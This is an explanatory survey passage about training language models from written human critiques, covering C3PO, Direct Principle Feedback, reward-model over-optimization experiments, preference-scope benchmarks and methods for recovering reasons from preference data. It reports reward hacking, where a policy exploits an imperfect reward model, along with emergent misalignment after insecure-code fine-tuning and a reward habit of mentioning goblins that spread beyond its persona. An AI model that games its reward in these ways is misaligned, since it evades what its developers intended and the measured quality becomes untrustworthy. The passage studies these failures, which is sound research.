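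Even the best judge rarely gave the same reasons as the annotators. On pairs that all the compared judges got right, the researchers broke each critique into individual claims and matched them with a more detailed list of the human critic's points. The Gemma judge trained with EnGRICH reached an F1 of 19%, up from 15% without the process reward. A low score may mean that the judge missed what mattered or that annotators wrote down only some of their reasons, and it isn't clear from the data which.

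Human critiques can also be a poor guide for some users. Wang and colleagues note that critiques from HelpSteer3 may not transfer to groups with different preferences, such as people from other regions or cultures. If they don't, a process reward based on them would teach the judge reasons that those groups don't share.

### Training against a judge

Accuracy on a benchmark doesn't show how reliable a judge remains when another model is trained to maximize its scores. Training pushes that model toward answers the judge overrates, and after a while the reward may keep rising while real quality falls. This is called over-optimization.

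Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, tested whether written feedback delays it. In their main experiment, Qwen3-8B learned to write short stories. A stronger model acted as the expert. It wrote a long critique of a story, considered what score the story deserved, and then gave a number from 0 to 100. The expert was too expensive to grade every story, so a cheaper reward model, also based on Qwen3-8B, learned to imitate it and supplied the rewards. Every few hundred steps, the expert graded a fresh batch of stories, which were added to the reward model's training data.

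Training directly on the expert's scores raised story quality by 39 points but took about 100,000 gradings. The table shows how much of that gain each type of reward model recovered.

| What the reward model learned from | Gradings at the start | Gradings per update | Share of the gain recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (the expert's instructions only) | 0 | 0 | 8% |
| Critiques, deliberation and scores | 20,000 | 10,000 | 100% |
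| Critiques, deliberation and scores | 3,000 | 1,500 | about 80% |
| Critiques only | 3,000 | 1,500 | about 80% |
| Scores only | 20,000 | 10,000 | over-optimized within 200 steps of each update |

The scores-only reward model had as much data as the best one. Each update restored its agreement with the expert, but the agreement dropped again within a few hundred steps. This may be because a score alone doesn't show which features of a story earned it, so the reward model relies on features that merely tend to accompany good stories, and training exaggerates those.

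However, the comparison changes two things at once. A reward model trained on full gradings writes out its reasoning before scoring, as the critique-then-score models do, while the scores-only model produces a number directly through an added output layer. So the experiment can't show how much of the benefit comes from the expert's words and how much from reasoning before scoring.

In the critiques-only version, the reward model received the expert's critique in its prompt and wrote its own grading of the story. The researchers discarded any grading that mentioned the critique, then trained the reward model to produce the remaining gradings without the critique in its prompt. Leaving out the expert's scores did not hurt performance, which is useful because people often find it easier to comment on a story than to score it on a 100-point scale. The expert model's scores for the same story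 varied by four or five points between gradings.

Putting the expert's judgment in the reward model's prompt, as a rubric or as graded examples, recovered at most about 35% of the gain, much less than training on it did. Ye and Benton also trained a stronger model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to write plans for AI safety experiments. Learning from full gradings recovered the whole gain with about a tenth as many gradings as direct training, but they didn't test a scores-only reward model on this task.

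The "expert" was always a language model, Claude Opus 4.1 for the stories and Claude Opus 4.5 for the plans. A model can write thousands of long critiques to the same standard, which few people could do. Each method had only one or two training runs, and results could vary considerably between runs that differed only in their random seed. The method also needs a large first batch of gradings. When Ye and Benton trained the Qwen reward model on a small number, it agreed with the expert less than before training, and they recommend starting with thousands.

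## How far does one general remark spread when it becomes many training pairs?

Most critiques concern a single answer. "You left out the nurse" is about an existing summary, so a developer can pair that summary with its refinement. A standing request, such as "no emojis in emails to my boss", combines a change (no emojis) with a scope (emails to the boss) and covers answers the model hasn't written yet. To build preference pairs from it, someone has to invent the prompts, and training on those pairs can then spread the change to other prompts.

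People may rarely state their wishes this generally. In *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026), a benchmark with simulated users, 1,032 of the judged sentences commented on the assistant's current reply, and only 21 turned the reaction into a general request. The researchers told the simulator to reveal preferences through reactions, so the ratio partly reflects that instruction.

The clinic reader's complaint about the nurse could become the standing request "always include the contact person", but that request can't apply to every answer the model writes.

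### Inventing the prompts

Stephan and colleagues use a language model to determine the scope of a single sentence of feedback. In their method, C3PO (Contextualized Critiques with Constrained Preference Optimization), GPT-4 lists categories of prompts slightly broader than the feedback's topic, then writes two kinds of prompt for each category. The feedback clearly applies to in-scope prompts. Near-scope prompts look similar, but the model's behavior on them should stay the same. Out-of-scope prompts are unrelated to the feedback and come from a public collection of instructions.

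For "always include the contact person", the three kinds might look like this:

| Kind | Example prompt | What training does |
|---|---|---|
| In scope | Summarize for patients: "The vaccination desk moves to room 12 on Monday. Questions: Ana Ruiz, extension 4." | Prefers the summary that names Ana Ruiz |
| Near scope | Summarize for the board: "Repairs cost 4% more this quarter. Questions: Tom Hale, finance office." | Keeps the model's original summary |
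| Out of scope | Why does the sea have tides? | Keeps the model's original answer |

The model under training answers all the prompts, then revises its in-scope answers to follow the request, which gives the preference pairs.

Near-scope prompts are the hardest to write, because a careless one falls inside the scope. The instructions therefore tell GPT-4 to revise its own list. In their worked example, the topic to avoid is the quality of Airbus airplanes. A draft prompt asks for a news story about an Airbus crash caused by a quality issue, and the revision changes Airbus to Boeing.

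### The combined loss

C3PO adds two likelihood terms to DPO:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{C3PO}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\text{in scope}) + \lambda_1 \mathcal{L}_{\text{likelihood}}(\text{out of scope}) + \lambda_2 \mathcal{L}_{\text{likelihood}}(\text{near scope}).$$

The likelihood terms use the original model's own answers as targets. Training a model on its own samples has almost no average effect at first, so these terms matter mainly once the DPO term has started to change the model's behavior on those prompts.

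A toy model shows why both terms are useful. Suppose the log-odds that a summary or answer names a contact person are $a + c + b$, where $a$ applies to every prompt, $c$ only to clinic documents, and $b$ only to notices for patients. Initially $a = -3$ and the others are zero, so the model names a contact 5% of the time. Training on patient notices raises all three numbers equally, because all three affect those prompts. When their sum reaches 2, the model names a contact in 88% of patient notices, but how often it does so elsewhere depends on the other training data.

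| Training data | Patient notice | Clinic budget | Tides |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-scope pairs only | 88% | 58% | 21% |
| With out-of-scope answers | 88% | 38% | 5% |
| With near-scope answers as well | 88% | 5% | 5% |

Questions about tides keep $a$ from changing but don't involve $c$, so the model still adds contacts to budgets. It can learn to distinguish patient notices from other clinic documents only from near-scope examples.

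The numbers for a real network are not this simple, but the settings that worked for Stephan and colleagues fit this picture, since both weights had to be above zero. They set $\lambda_1$ to 0.2. Raising $\lambda_2$ above 0.1 made the model follow the request much less and barely reduced the spread further.

### The test on 100 requests

Stephan and colleagues wrote 50 requests and had GPT-4 write another 50. One was for a heart or kiss emoji in every text to a girlfriend named Maddie, and another was for alliteration in suggested brand names. For each request, they trained Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, a 2023 model, with 960 near-scope and 960 out-of-scope prompts, keeping a fifth of the prompts in each category for testing.

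The scores compare each trained model's answer with the original model's answer to the same prompt. A simple rule checked 14 of the requests, such as those about length or particular words, and gave 1 if only the new answer followed the request, −1 if only the old one did, and 0 otherwise. For the other 86, GPT-4 rated which answer followed the request better, on a scale converted to the same range.

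The in-scope score is the average over in-scope prompts, so higher is better. The spread score is the average absolute value over near-scope and out-of-scope prompts, so lower is better. The overall score is

$$S_{\text{overall}} = \frac{S_{\text{in}} + (1 - S_{\text{out}})}{2}.$$

| Method | In scope | Spread | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request in the prompt | 0.677 | 0.503 | 0.587 |
| Request in the prompt, with reasoning about whether it applies | 0.402 | 0.246 | 0.578 |
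| Imitation of the rewrites | 0.470 | 0.269 | 0.601 |
| Imitation, with the two extra likelihood terms | 0.367 | 0.133 | 0.617 |
| DPO alone | 0.326 | 0.517 | 0.405 |
| C3PO | 0.563 | 0.150 | 0.707 |

A model that never changed would score 0 on the first two measures and 0.5 overall, so DPO alone did worse than leaving the model untouched, and most of the alternatives did only slightly better. C3PO had by far the best balance. The C3PO paper's abstract describes adherence as comparable to putting the request in the prompt, but the prompt's in-scope score was 0.11 higher, several times the stated margins of about 0.03. However, prompting requires including the request with every later query, so prompts grow as requests accumulate.

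The spread score probably overstates the problem for every method. It counts changes in either direction, so random differences between two answers add up instead of canceling. An answer that lost a quality also scores the same as one that wrongly gained it.

### Why DPO alone did worse on both counts

DPO's spread is the easier result to explain. Its training data contained only in-scope prompts, so the loss did not restrain the model on other prompts, as in the first row of the toy example. A $\beta$ of 0.1 also lets the model move far from its reference.

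Its poor in-scope score is more surprising because C3PO used the same preference pairs and reached 0.563. The two added terms contain no information about the request, so they can't have taught the model to follow it. They most likely prevented damage, such as likelihood displacement or the repetitive outputs of Misra and colleagues' DPO models. Likelihood training on ordinary answers, even to unrelated prompts, would counteract both. Adding the same terms to imitation training made the model follow the request less, probably because imitation training was already stable.

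Stephan and colleagues don't give a cause, and their evidence for this explanation is indirect. DPO's in-scope score has the widest margin of any method (0.048), which would fit a method that worked for some requests and failed badly for others. The DPO sample they print is one of the successes. Asked to use a question-and-answer format in brochures for a healthcare clinic, the model did so fluently, though four of its nine questions began "How can I". C3PO's sample had faults too, including an answer that ends with "These programs include:" and no list. The adherence score ignores such faults because it only measures which answer follows the request better.

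### A stricter constraint, and two requests at once

Likelihood training on an original answer protects only the words in that answer. Stephan and colleagues also tried a stronger version, which trains the model to match the original model's probability for every possible token at each position, but in-scope adherence dropped substantially. They suggest that the model may need some freedom to change subtly on other prompts to learn the request at all, and they leave open how strict the constraint should be.

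Users usually have more than one request. Each C3PO run trains only a small set of added parameters (LoRA weights), so a developer can add up the weights learned from two requests. Across ten pairs of requests, the combined models followed both about as well as models trained on each separately, and the spread didn't grow. This is encouraging, but a user may accumulate dozens of requests, and some will conflict. For example, "No emojis in emails to my boss" and "use emojis with my friends" conflict if the boss is also a friend.

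### Training the skill of obeying a request

A developer can leave the request in the prompt and train the model to follow requests of that kind, which avoids fixing the remark's scope during training. *Suppressing Pink Elephants with Direct Principle Feedback* (Castricato, Lile and colleagues, 2024) does this for instructions to avoid a topic. In its example, the operator of a chatbot for students applying to British universities doesn't want it to discuss American ones. Language models of the time often failed to follow such instructions, and naming the forbidden topic in the prompt could make them mention it more.

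GPT-4 produced about 2,500 pairs of similar but contrasting subjects, such as Nike and Adidas. StableBeluga2-70B then wrote conversations in which a chatbot drifted from the permitted subject to the forbidden one, criticized the chatbot's last reply, and rewrote it without the forbidden subject. Filters removed conversations in which the forbidden subject appeared too early, was missing from the original reply, or remained in the rewrite, leaving 162,000 conversations. Direct Principle Feedback runs DPO on the original reply and its rewrite, without ranking sampled answers.

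The researchers trained two OpenHermes models, based on Llama 2, and tested them on subjects that didn't appear in training. The table shows how often each model mentioned the forbidden subject.

| Model | No instruction | Told to avoid the subject |
|---|---|---|
| OpenHermes 7B | 33% | 36% |
| OpenHermes 7B, trained | 34% | 17% |
| OpenHermes 13B | 34% | 34% |
| OpenHermes 13B, trained | 34% | 15% |
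| Llama 2 13B Chat | 33% | 25% |
| GPT-4 | 33% | 13% |

The first column shows that, without the instruction, the trained models mentioned the subjects as often as before, so training hadn't made them avoid those subjects by default. The method had no near-scope examples, but the forbidden subject varied between conversations and only the instruction identified it, so a habit of avoiding particular subjects would have helped little in training. Castricato and colleagues also used a $\beta$ of 0.5 to keep the models close to their starting point.

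The measure counts mentions, so a model that refused to discuss anything would get a perfect score. The researchers read the outputs and found that they were coherent and usually changed the subject gracefully. MT-Bench scores changed little, from 5.19 to 5.28 for the smaller model and from 6.28 to 6.09 for the larger. The researchers didn't test whether a model told to avoid one university also avoids others, or whether it can avoid a whole category.

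Direct Principle Feedback trains the model once and lets each operator name a topic later, but it covers only one type of request. C3PO can take almost any request but needs a new training run for each.

### Who decides where a request applies?

C3PO relies on GPT-4 to guess where each request applies. GPT-4 wrote the in-scope and near-scope prompts for both training and testing, wrote half of the requests, and judged 86 of the 100. A low spread score therefore mainly shows that the trained model learned GPT-4's boundary, which may not be the user's. Castricato and colleagues also used GPT-4 as a judge, but they compared it with two of the authors on 200 answers. It agreed with them 98.5% and 94.5% of the time, about as often as they agreed with each other. However, it was judging whether a reply mentions a subject, which is much easier than judging whether a request applies.

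The prompts also leave out the difficult cases. GPT-4 is instructed to write in-scope prompts so clearly within the topic that a person would always have to edit the answer, and near-scope prompts whose answers never need an edit. Someone who wants no emojis in emails to their boss probably wants none in emails to their boss's boss either. But GPT-4 could reasonably treat an email to the boss's boss as near scope. C3PO would then train the model to keep the emojis, and the spread score would count dropping them as a fault. The user wants some spread, but one sentence of feedback doesn't show how much.

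Language models from 2026 still have trouble judging when a preference applies. *BenchPreS* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) gave models a stored user profile with preferences such as a humorous tone or a nickname, then asked for formal messages, such as a letter to a tax official. People decided which preferences suited each message, and the benchmark includes only the clear cases. The table shows how often four models applied unsuitable and suitable preferences, first with an ordinary prompt and then with an instruction to use only the preferences that suit the task.

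| Model | Unsuitable | Unsuitable, with instruction | Suitable | Suitable, with instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86% | 13% | 89% | 85% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 61% | 41% | 88% | 85% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 53% | 14% | 88% | 85% |
| GPT-5.2 | 41% | 22% | 87% | 87% |

The instruction lowered these models' in-scope scores only slightly, whereas asking Mistral-7B to reason about whether a request applied cut its in-scope score from 0.677 to 0.402. The case for training each request into the weights is therefore weaker for stronger models, at least where the right choice is obvious.

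Models still struggle with subtler situations. *PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026) kept a preference and a request the same and changed only the circumstances, so that the preference should guide one answer and not the other. It tested eight models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5. When the models wrote their own answers, both answers were appropriate in only 3.6% to 18.3% of pairs. In 71% to 92% of pairs, the model used the preference both times. In one case, a user who drinks only hand-poured coffee had just enough credit for the self-service urn. Claude Opus 5 picked the right reply from a list of four, but when it wrote its own, it told the user to skip the urn and visit another shop.

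Most models did much better at choosing a reply than at writing one. This is mildly encouraging for methods like C3PO, which ask a model to sort prompts explicitly before any training. It doesn't validate the sorting, because GPT-5.5 wrote the situations and another model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, judged the written answers. But two people checked 200 pairs from a revised version of the collection and almost always agreed on where the preference applied.

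Users could also set the boundary themselves. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) shows users answers that draw on their stored information in different ways, then uses their choices to teach a reward model whether and how that information should shape a reply. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026) found that models overgeneralize from limited evidence about a user, and recommends giving people direct control over what a system remembers and when it uses that information.

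### Remarks in real conversations

Real conversations contain many remarks, but users rarely say how widely those remarks apply. *WildReward* (2026), which trains a reward model on real conversations, found that about 82% of users' follow-up messages give no explicit feedback on the previous answer. By contrast, *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) reports that 83% of user messages after the fifth turn are renewed attempts that include feedback. The two projects classified messages differently, so the figures don't necessarily conflict.

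Even when a remark is clear, it can be hard to tell which answer it refers to. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) treats each remark as a comment on the latest reply, but acknowledges that users sometimes mean an earlier one. Training on this feedback improved scores on MT-Bench but not on a harder benchmark.

Kleine Buening and colleagues train on the user's next message, so they don't need to invent prompts. In one of their examples, a user asks for a yes or no, gets a full sentence, and complains, "I said YES or NO only." Training lowers the probability of the extra words after that original question. Nobody has to decide how widely the complaint applies, but because the loss doesn't limit this, how far the lesson spreads depends on the network.

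Pooling remarks from different users adds another problem, because each request reflects what one person wants. Users in the 2025 study of real interactions differed in the tone, detail and structure they wanted. A model trained on the pooled remarks can apply one user's wish for brevity to a user who wants long explanations.

### When narrow training changes behavior broadly

The most extreme cases of spread come from research on harmful training data. Betley and colleagues trained models to write insecure code, and the models then behaved badly on unrelated topics, an effect known as emergent misalignment. When the researchers presented the same code as material for a security course, most of the effect disappeared, according to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026). The context around an example can therefore affect how far its lesson spreads, and a preference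 pair built from a critique usually drops that context.

Training on harmless data can also change a model's behavior beyond what the data covers. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) describes a model that learned to give nineteenth-century bird names and began to behave as if it were living in that century.

These experiments are an imperfect guide to ordinary feedback, partly because models are rarely trained on only one narrow kind of data. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) cites an argument for mixing in benign data to make the tests more realistic, and C3PO's extra prompts are one such mixture. Measured rates of emergent misalignment also change when researchers rescore the same answers with a different judge or threshold, according to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026). The cause of emergent misalignment is still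 disputed.

OpenAI's training of ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality is a closer parallel to a standing request. OpenAI used a reward that applied only when that personality was on. *Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that the reward happened to favor answers that mentioned goblins and other creatures. In 76.2% of the audited datasets, it tended to score such answers above others to the same problem. The Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions, or about 80 times as many mentions per response as the rest of ChatGPT.

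During training, mentions of creatures rose by nearly the same proportion in answers without the Nerdy prompt as in answers with it. OpenAI attributes this to transfer from the Nerdy training, and says later training can reinforce such a habit when it reuses the model's own answers as examples. The company removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data, but GPT-5.5 had already started training. OpenAI also added an instruction to the prompt for Codex, its coding tool, to suppress the habit.

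## Can the critique be read back out of the training signal?

OpenAI discovered that a reward favored goblins only after the habit had spread. Before training, a developer can check a converted critique by testing whether a reader can recover the original from it. The developer hides the critique, gives the reader (a person or a capable model) the prompt and the converted signal, and asks which of several plausible critiques the person wrote. A second reader chooses from the same critiques with only the prompt and the original answer, because anyone who has the clinic's notice can see that "Thursday" is wrong without the signal. If the first reader picks the real critique more often than the second, the conversion kept some of its content.

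### A ceiling on what training can pass on

The data-processing inequality, a result from information theory, explains why this test matters. Processing data can lose information about where the data came from, but it can't create any. A model trained only on the converted signal therefore can't hold more information about the critique than the signal does:

$$I(C;\theta \mid K) \le I(C;S \mid K).$$

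$C$ is the critique, $S$ the converted signal and $\theta$ the trained model. $K$ is everything available without the critique, including the starting model, the prompt and the original answer. $I(C;S \mid K)$ is the average number of bits $S$ reveals about $C$ to someone who already knows $K$. The inequality holds if the critique affects training only through $S$. For example, a score from 1 to 10 carries at most about 3.3 bits, so a model trained on that score alone can't learn more than that about the critique, however long it trains.

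The reading test can prove that information is present but not that it is absent, because a reader who fails may be too weak to find it.

The ceiling applies only to information about the critique. A refiner adds its own knowledge, so a model can learn things from a preference pair that were not in the critique. For example, the "Friday" in the clinic refinement came from the notice, not the critique.

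An improved answer is weak evidence that the refiner used the critique. In *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*, Kim, Khalifa and colleagues (2026) varied the critic and the refiner separately on writing tasks. Larger critics wrote critiques that a judge model rated higher, but the revisions improved little on average. Larger refiners given the same critiques followed them more closely and improved the answers much more. The researchers therefore had a judge read the prompt, both answers and the critique together, and rate whether the critique named a real weakness, whether the refiner acted on it and whether that aspect improved. An 8-billion-parameter critic trained on this rating beat a 120-billion-parameter critic without that training.

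### Four readings of one pair

*From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) describes a student who chooses Brown University over Penn State. People assume that the student chose Brown for its small classes, not because it comes first in the alphabet. But the Bradley-Terry model treats every difference between the options as an equally plausible reason for the choice.

The clinic pair has the same problem. The refinement changes "Thursday" to "Friday" and adds "for urgent needs, call the on-call nurse." A reader who sees only the two summaries could explain the preference in at least four ways: the original had the wrong day, was too short, lacked a contact or was too blunt. The critic may have had one or more of these four complaints, which gives 15 possible combinations.

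| Reading | One pair | Two-step chain | "Thursday" marked | Score of 3 out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong day | possible | established | established | possible |
| Too short | possible | possible | possible | possible |
| Missing contact | possible | possible | possible | possible |
| Too blunt | possible | possible | possible | possible |
| Combinations left | 15 | 7 | 8 | 15 |

The two-step chain corrects the day and then adds the nurse. If each edit addresses a complaint, the first edit shows that the day was wrong, since nothing else changed. The second edit could address one or more of the other three complaints, which leaves seven combinations. A mark on "Thursday" also shows that the day was wrong. It gives no information about the other three complaints, because a missing contact has no words to mark, so eight combinations remain. If all 15 combinations were equally likely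 at the start, the chain and the mark would each provide about one bit of information.

The score is consistent with everything on this list, and also with complaints that the pair makes unlikely. The refinement still has "3 pm", so the refiner probably saw nothing wrong with the hour, but the hour could be the only reason for a score of 3.

One more comparison could distinguish the remaining explanations. Suppose the critic also sees "The clinic will close at 3 pm on Friday for repairs; we are very sorry for any inconvenience." It is as long as the refinement, at 18 words, and more polite. If the critic still prefers the refinement, neither length nor bluntness explains the choice, and the missing contact becomes the best explanation.

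### Recovering reasons from many choices

A large dataset can help separate the real reasons for a choice from accidental differences, because the real reasons recur while the accidental differences vary from pair to pair. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) turns choices back into written principles. A language model reads each pair with its label and proposes principles that would explain the choice. The program groups similar principles and keeps one from each group. The model then applies each remaining principle to the pairs, and the program keeps those that reproduce the most labels.

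The researchers first tried the method on 30 pairs built from three known rules, such as preferring cats to dogs, and the recovered principles often closely matched the rules. On real human choices, a judge model that followed the recovered principles agreed with held-out labels about as often as the same judge without them, but this is hard to interpret because the judge already shared most people's preferences. When the researchers reversed every label, the judge agreed with 61% of held-out labels with the principles and 34% without them. The principles therefore contained information about the labels, though the judge still disagreed with 39% of them.

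By default, the method drops any principle that applies to fewer than 10% of pairs, so it would miss a complaint specific to clinic notices. Findeis and colleagues also warn that several sets of principles may fit the same choices equally well, and that a principle that fits may not be the one the annotators used.

*What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2025) starts from the differences between answers instead. The researchers convert each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtract one from the other. They then train a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rebuilds its input from a few active features, on these differences. It learns 32 features, about four of which are active for any pair. A language model describes each feature in words, such as "uses emojis", and a second model checks the description against other pairs.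 A regression then estimates how much each feature affects which answer is chosen when both are the same length.

Across seven datasets, these features predicted choices with an average AUC of 0.672, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A reward model that gives no reasons reached 0.766, so the features captured about two thirds of that model's improvement over guessing.

Movva and colleagues also came close to running the reading test. One dataset included annotators' written explanations, which their method never used. They used a judge model to compare these explanations with the active features, and at least one feature matched in 60.4% of 5,000 pairs. Four randomly chosen inactive features matched 33.3% of the time, so many explanations are vague enough to match by accident, and the true recovery rate is well below 60%.

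In their own comparison with Inverse Constitutional AI, 43 of their method's top 50 features significantly predicted choices, compared with 28 of 50 for the older method. The older method also did not detect that users of Chatbot Arena, where people vote between two models' answers, tended to vote against refusals of harmful requests.

The feature method uses embeddings of the answers alone, so it can't check an answer against its prompt. The researchers also removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics problems. The method would therefore miss a reason such as whether "Friday" matches the notice.

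No method can recover a preference about something that never varies in the data. If every summary in a dataset left out the nurse, the labels couldn't show that readers wanted the nurse mentioned. Movva and colleagues therefore distinguish the preferences a dataset can measure from those its labels express. A developer can examine the first kind before paying for labels.

### Starting with the reasons

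Wojtowicz and colleagues collect possible reasons before anyone chooses. A language model reads pairs of options, writes reasons for choosing each, and condenses the reasons into 10 or 15 named dimensions, such as "emotional depth" for movies. Their method then finds a direction in embedding space for each dimension and explains a person's choices using only those directions.

About 450 people made 20 choices each between actions in moral dilemmas, and about 450 others chose between movies. The named dimensions predicted held-out choices better than the same number of random directions, by 8.1 percentage points for dilemmas and 6.8 for movies. But random directions are an easy baseline, and directions chosen only because the options vary most along them did about as well as the named dimensions on movies and somewhat worse on dilemmas. Using named dimensions did not reduce accuracy, although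 much of the gain over random directions may come from discarding unimportant differences.

The evidence is weakest for language models' answers, where 15 dimensions covered only 6% of the variation between options, compared with 15% to 17% for dilemmas, movies and wines. The researchers also ran no experiment with people on these answers. A list written in advance also can't include reasons that the model didn't generate.

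Some participants could also remove inferences they thought were wrong. For movies, they preferred the resulting summaries of their taste, but the corrections didn't improve the predictions (a change of −0.7 points). A person's approval of a recovered reason therefore doesn't show that the reason predicts what they will choose.

People's own stated reasons can be just as loosely connected to their choices. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, studied 1,396 people who had said which qualities mattered to them, rated models' answers and written comments. Ratings rose by 5.56 points on a 100-point scale for each standard deviation of answer length. People who asked for shorter answers in other conversations gave length less weight, but rankings of abstract qualities such as factuality and helpfulness didn't predict that weight. Using the written comments improved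 predictions of held-out choices by only 0.13 percentage points, although the rules for detecting requests about length found only about a fifth of those requests.

When the reason recovered from the training signal differs from the written critique, the conversion isn't always the cause, because a rater may write that an answer was informative and still have been swayed by its length.

### Swapping the critiques

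A method that trains on critiques may work without using their content, since a bare verdict is sometimes enough. *Critique-GRPO* (2025) took problems that models trained by reinforcement learning had failed in all four attempts, and gave the models one of three kinds of feedback. The feedback was either a verdict on whether the answer was correct, that verdict plus the correct final answer, or a step-by-step evaluation of the solution. All three kinds let the models solve some of the problems.

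To find out whether the content matters, a developer can repeat the training with different critiques and keep everything else the same.

| Critique used | Clinic example | What it means if the real critique does no better |
|---|---|---|
| None | The refiner simply tries again | The method doesn't need critiques |
| Generic | "This could be clearer and more complete." | A request to improve is enough |
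| Swapped | A comment on another notice's summary | Any specific-sounding comment is enough |

The swap has to happen at the step that uses the critique. DPO doesn't take the critique as input, so swapping critiques after the refinements are written changes nothing. The developer has to swap them in the refiner's prompt and build new pairs. If a method takes critiques as input during training, as CUT and some reward models do, swapping them in the training data is enough.

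Critiques should also be swapped only between similar prompts. A comment about a recipe is so clearly out of place in a clinic summary that a model could learn to ignore it. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) tested AI-written peer reviews by comparing each one with human reviews of a different paper from the same journal and field. If the AI's reviews were mostly generic, they would overlap with human reviews of the other paper almost as much as with human reviews of the same paper.

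Just and colleagues ran a form of this control in *Data-Centric Human Preference with Rationales for Direct Preference Alignment* (2024), another version of their paper. They trained models on rationales taken from other examples and on rationales rewritten to mean the opposite. The model trained on the original rationales won almost 90% of comparisons with the one trained on the opposites. The content of the rationales clearly affected training, but reversed rationales may themselves harm the model, so this result doesn't show how much the correct ones helped.

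Kapusuzoglu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write a stronger model's refined answer when given its own first answer and a critique in the prompt (*Critique-Guided Distillation for Robust Reasoning via Refinement*). At test time, the prompt contained only the question. On five mathematics tests, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained this way averaged 46.9%, compared with 43.7% for a model that imitated the stronger model's answers without critiques. This gap alone doesn't show that the critiques mattered, because the two models also learned from different answers. The researchers attribute the gains to how specific and relevant the critiques were, based on controlled ablations that changed one part of the method at a time.

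A control can also fail because the researchers measured the wrong thing. Chen and colleagues tested whether people who valued a quality rewarded it more in their ratings. When they measured qualities with simple text features, such as counting cautious phrases for safety, people's own priorities did not predict their ratings reliably better than priorities taken at random from other participants. When they used other people's impressions of each model instead, the average link was 0.93 for the matching quality and −0.06 for mismatched ones.

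### Recoverable does not mean learned

Even if a reader can recover the critique from the signal, training may not pass it on to the model. The data-processing inequality sets only an upper limit on how much information about the critique gets through. Wojtowicz and colleagues point out that a language model asked to explain a choice usually gives sensible reasons, but training on the same choice changes its weights without using that judgment. A model shown the clinic pair could easily say that the day was wrong, but the same model trained on the pair might only learn to write longer summaries, since that would also lower the loss.

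New prompts can show which lesson the model learned. Suppose the notice reads "The library will close at noon on Monday for staff training" and names no contact. A model that learned to check the day would write "Monday". If it learned that summaries should be longer, it would pad this one, and if it learned to always name a contact, it might invent one. An apology in the summary would suggest that it had learned to be less blunt.

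*Interpreting Learned Feedback Patterns in Large Language Models* trains probes, small predictors that read the trained model's internal activations, to estimate the feedback an output would have received. It then compares these estimates with the real feedback. A close match suggests that the model represents the feedback, but not that it uses this representation to generate text.

Retraining on changed data gives stronger evidence. Movva and colleagues trained a reward model on the Chatbot Arena votes, and it picked the safe answer 8.9% of the time, where guessing would give 25%. They then reversed the labels on the 1,000 pairs that most strongly showed the preference against refusals. The retrained model picked the safe answer 46.2% of the time, and its other scores stayed within the margin of error. The reward model had therefore learned the preference that the method recovered. A developer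 could test the clinic critique in the same way, by removing every pair whose critique was that the summary should name a contact, retraining, and counting how often the new summaries still name one.
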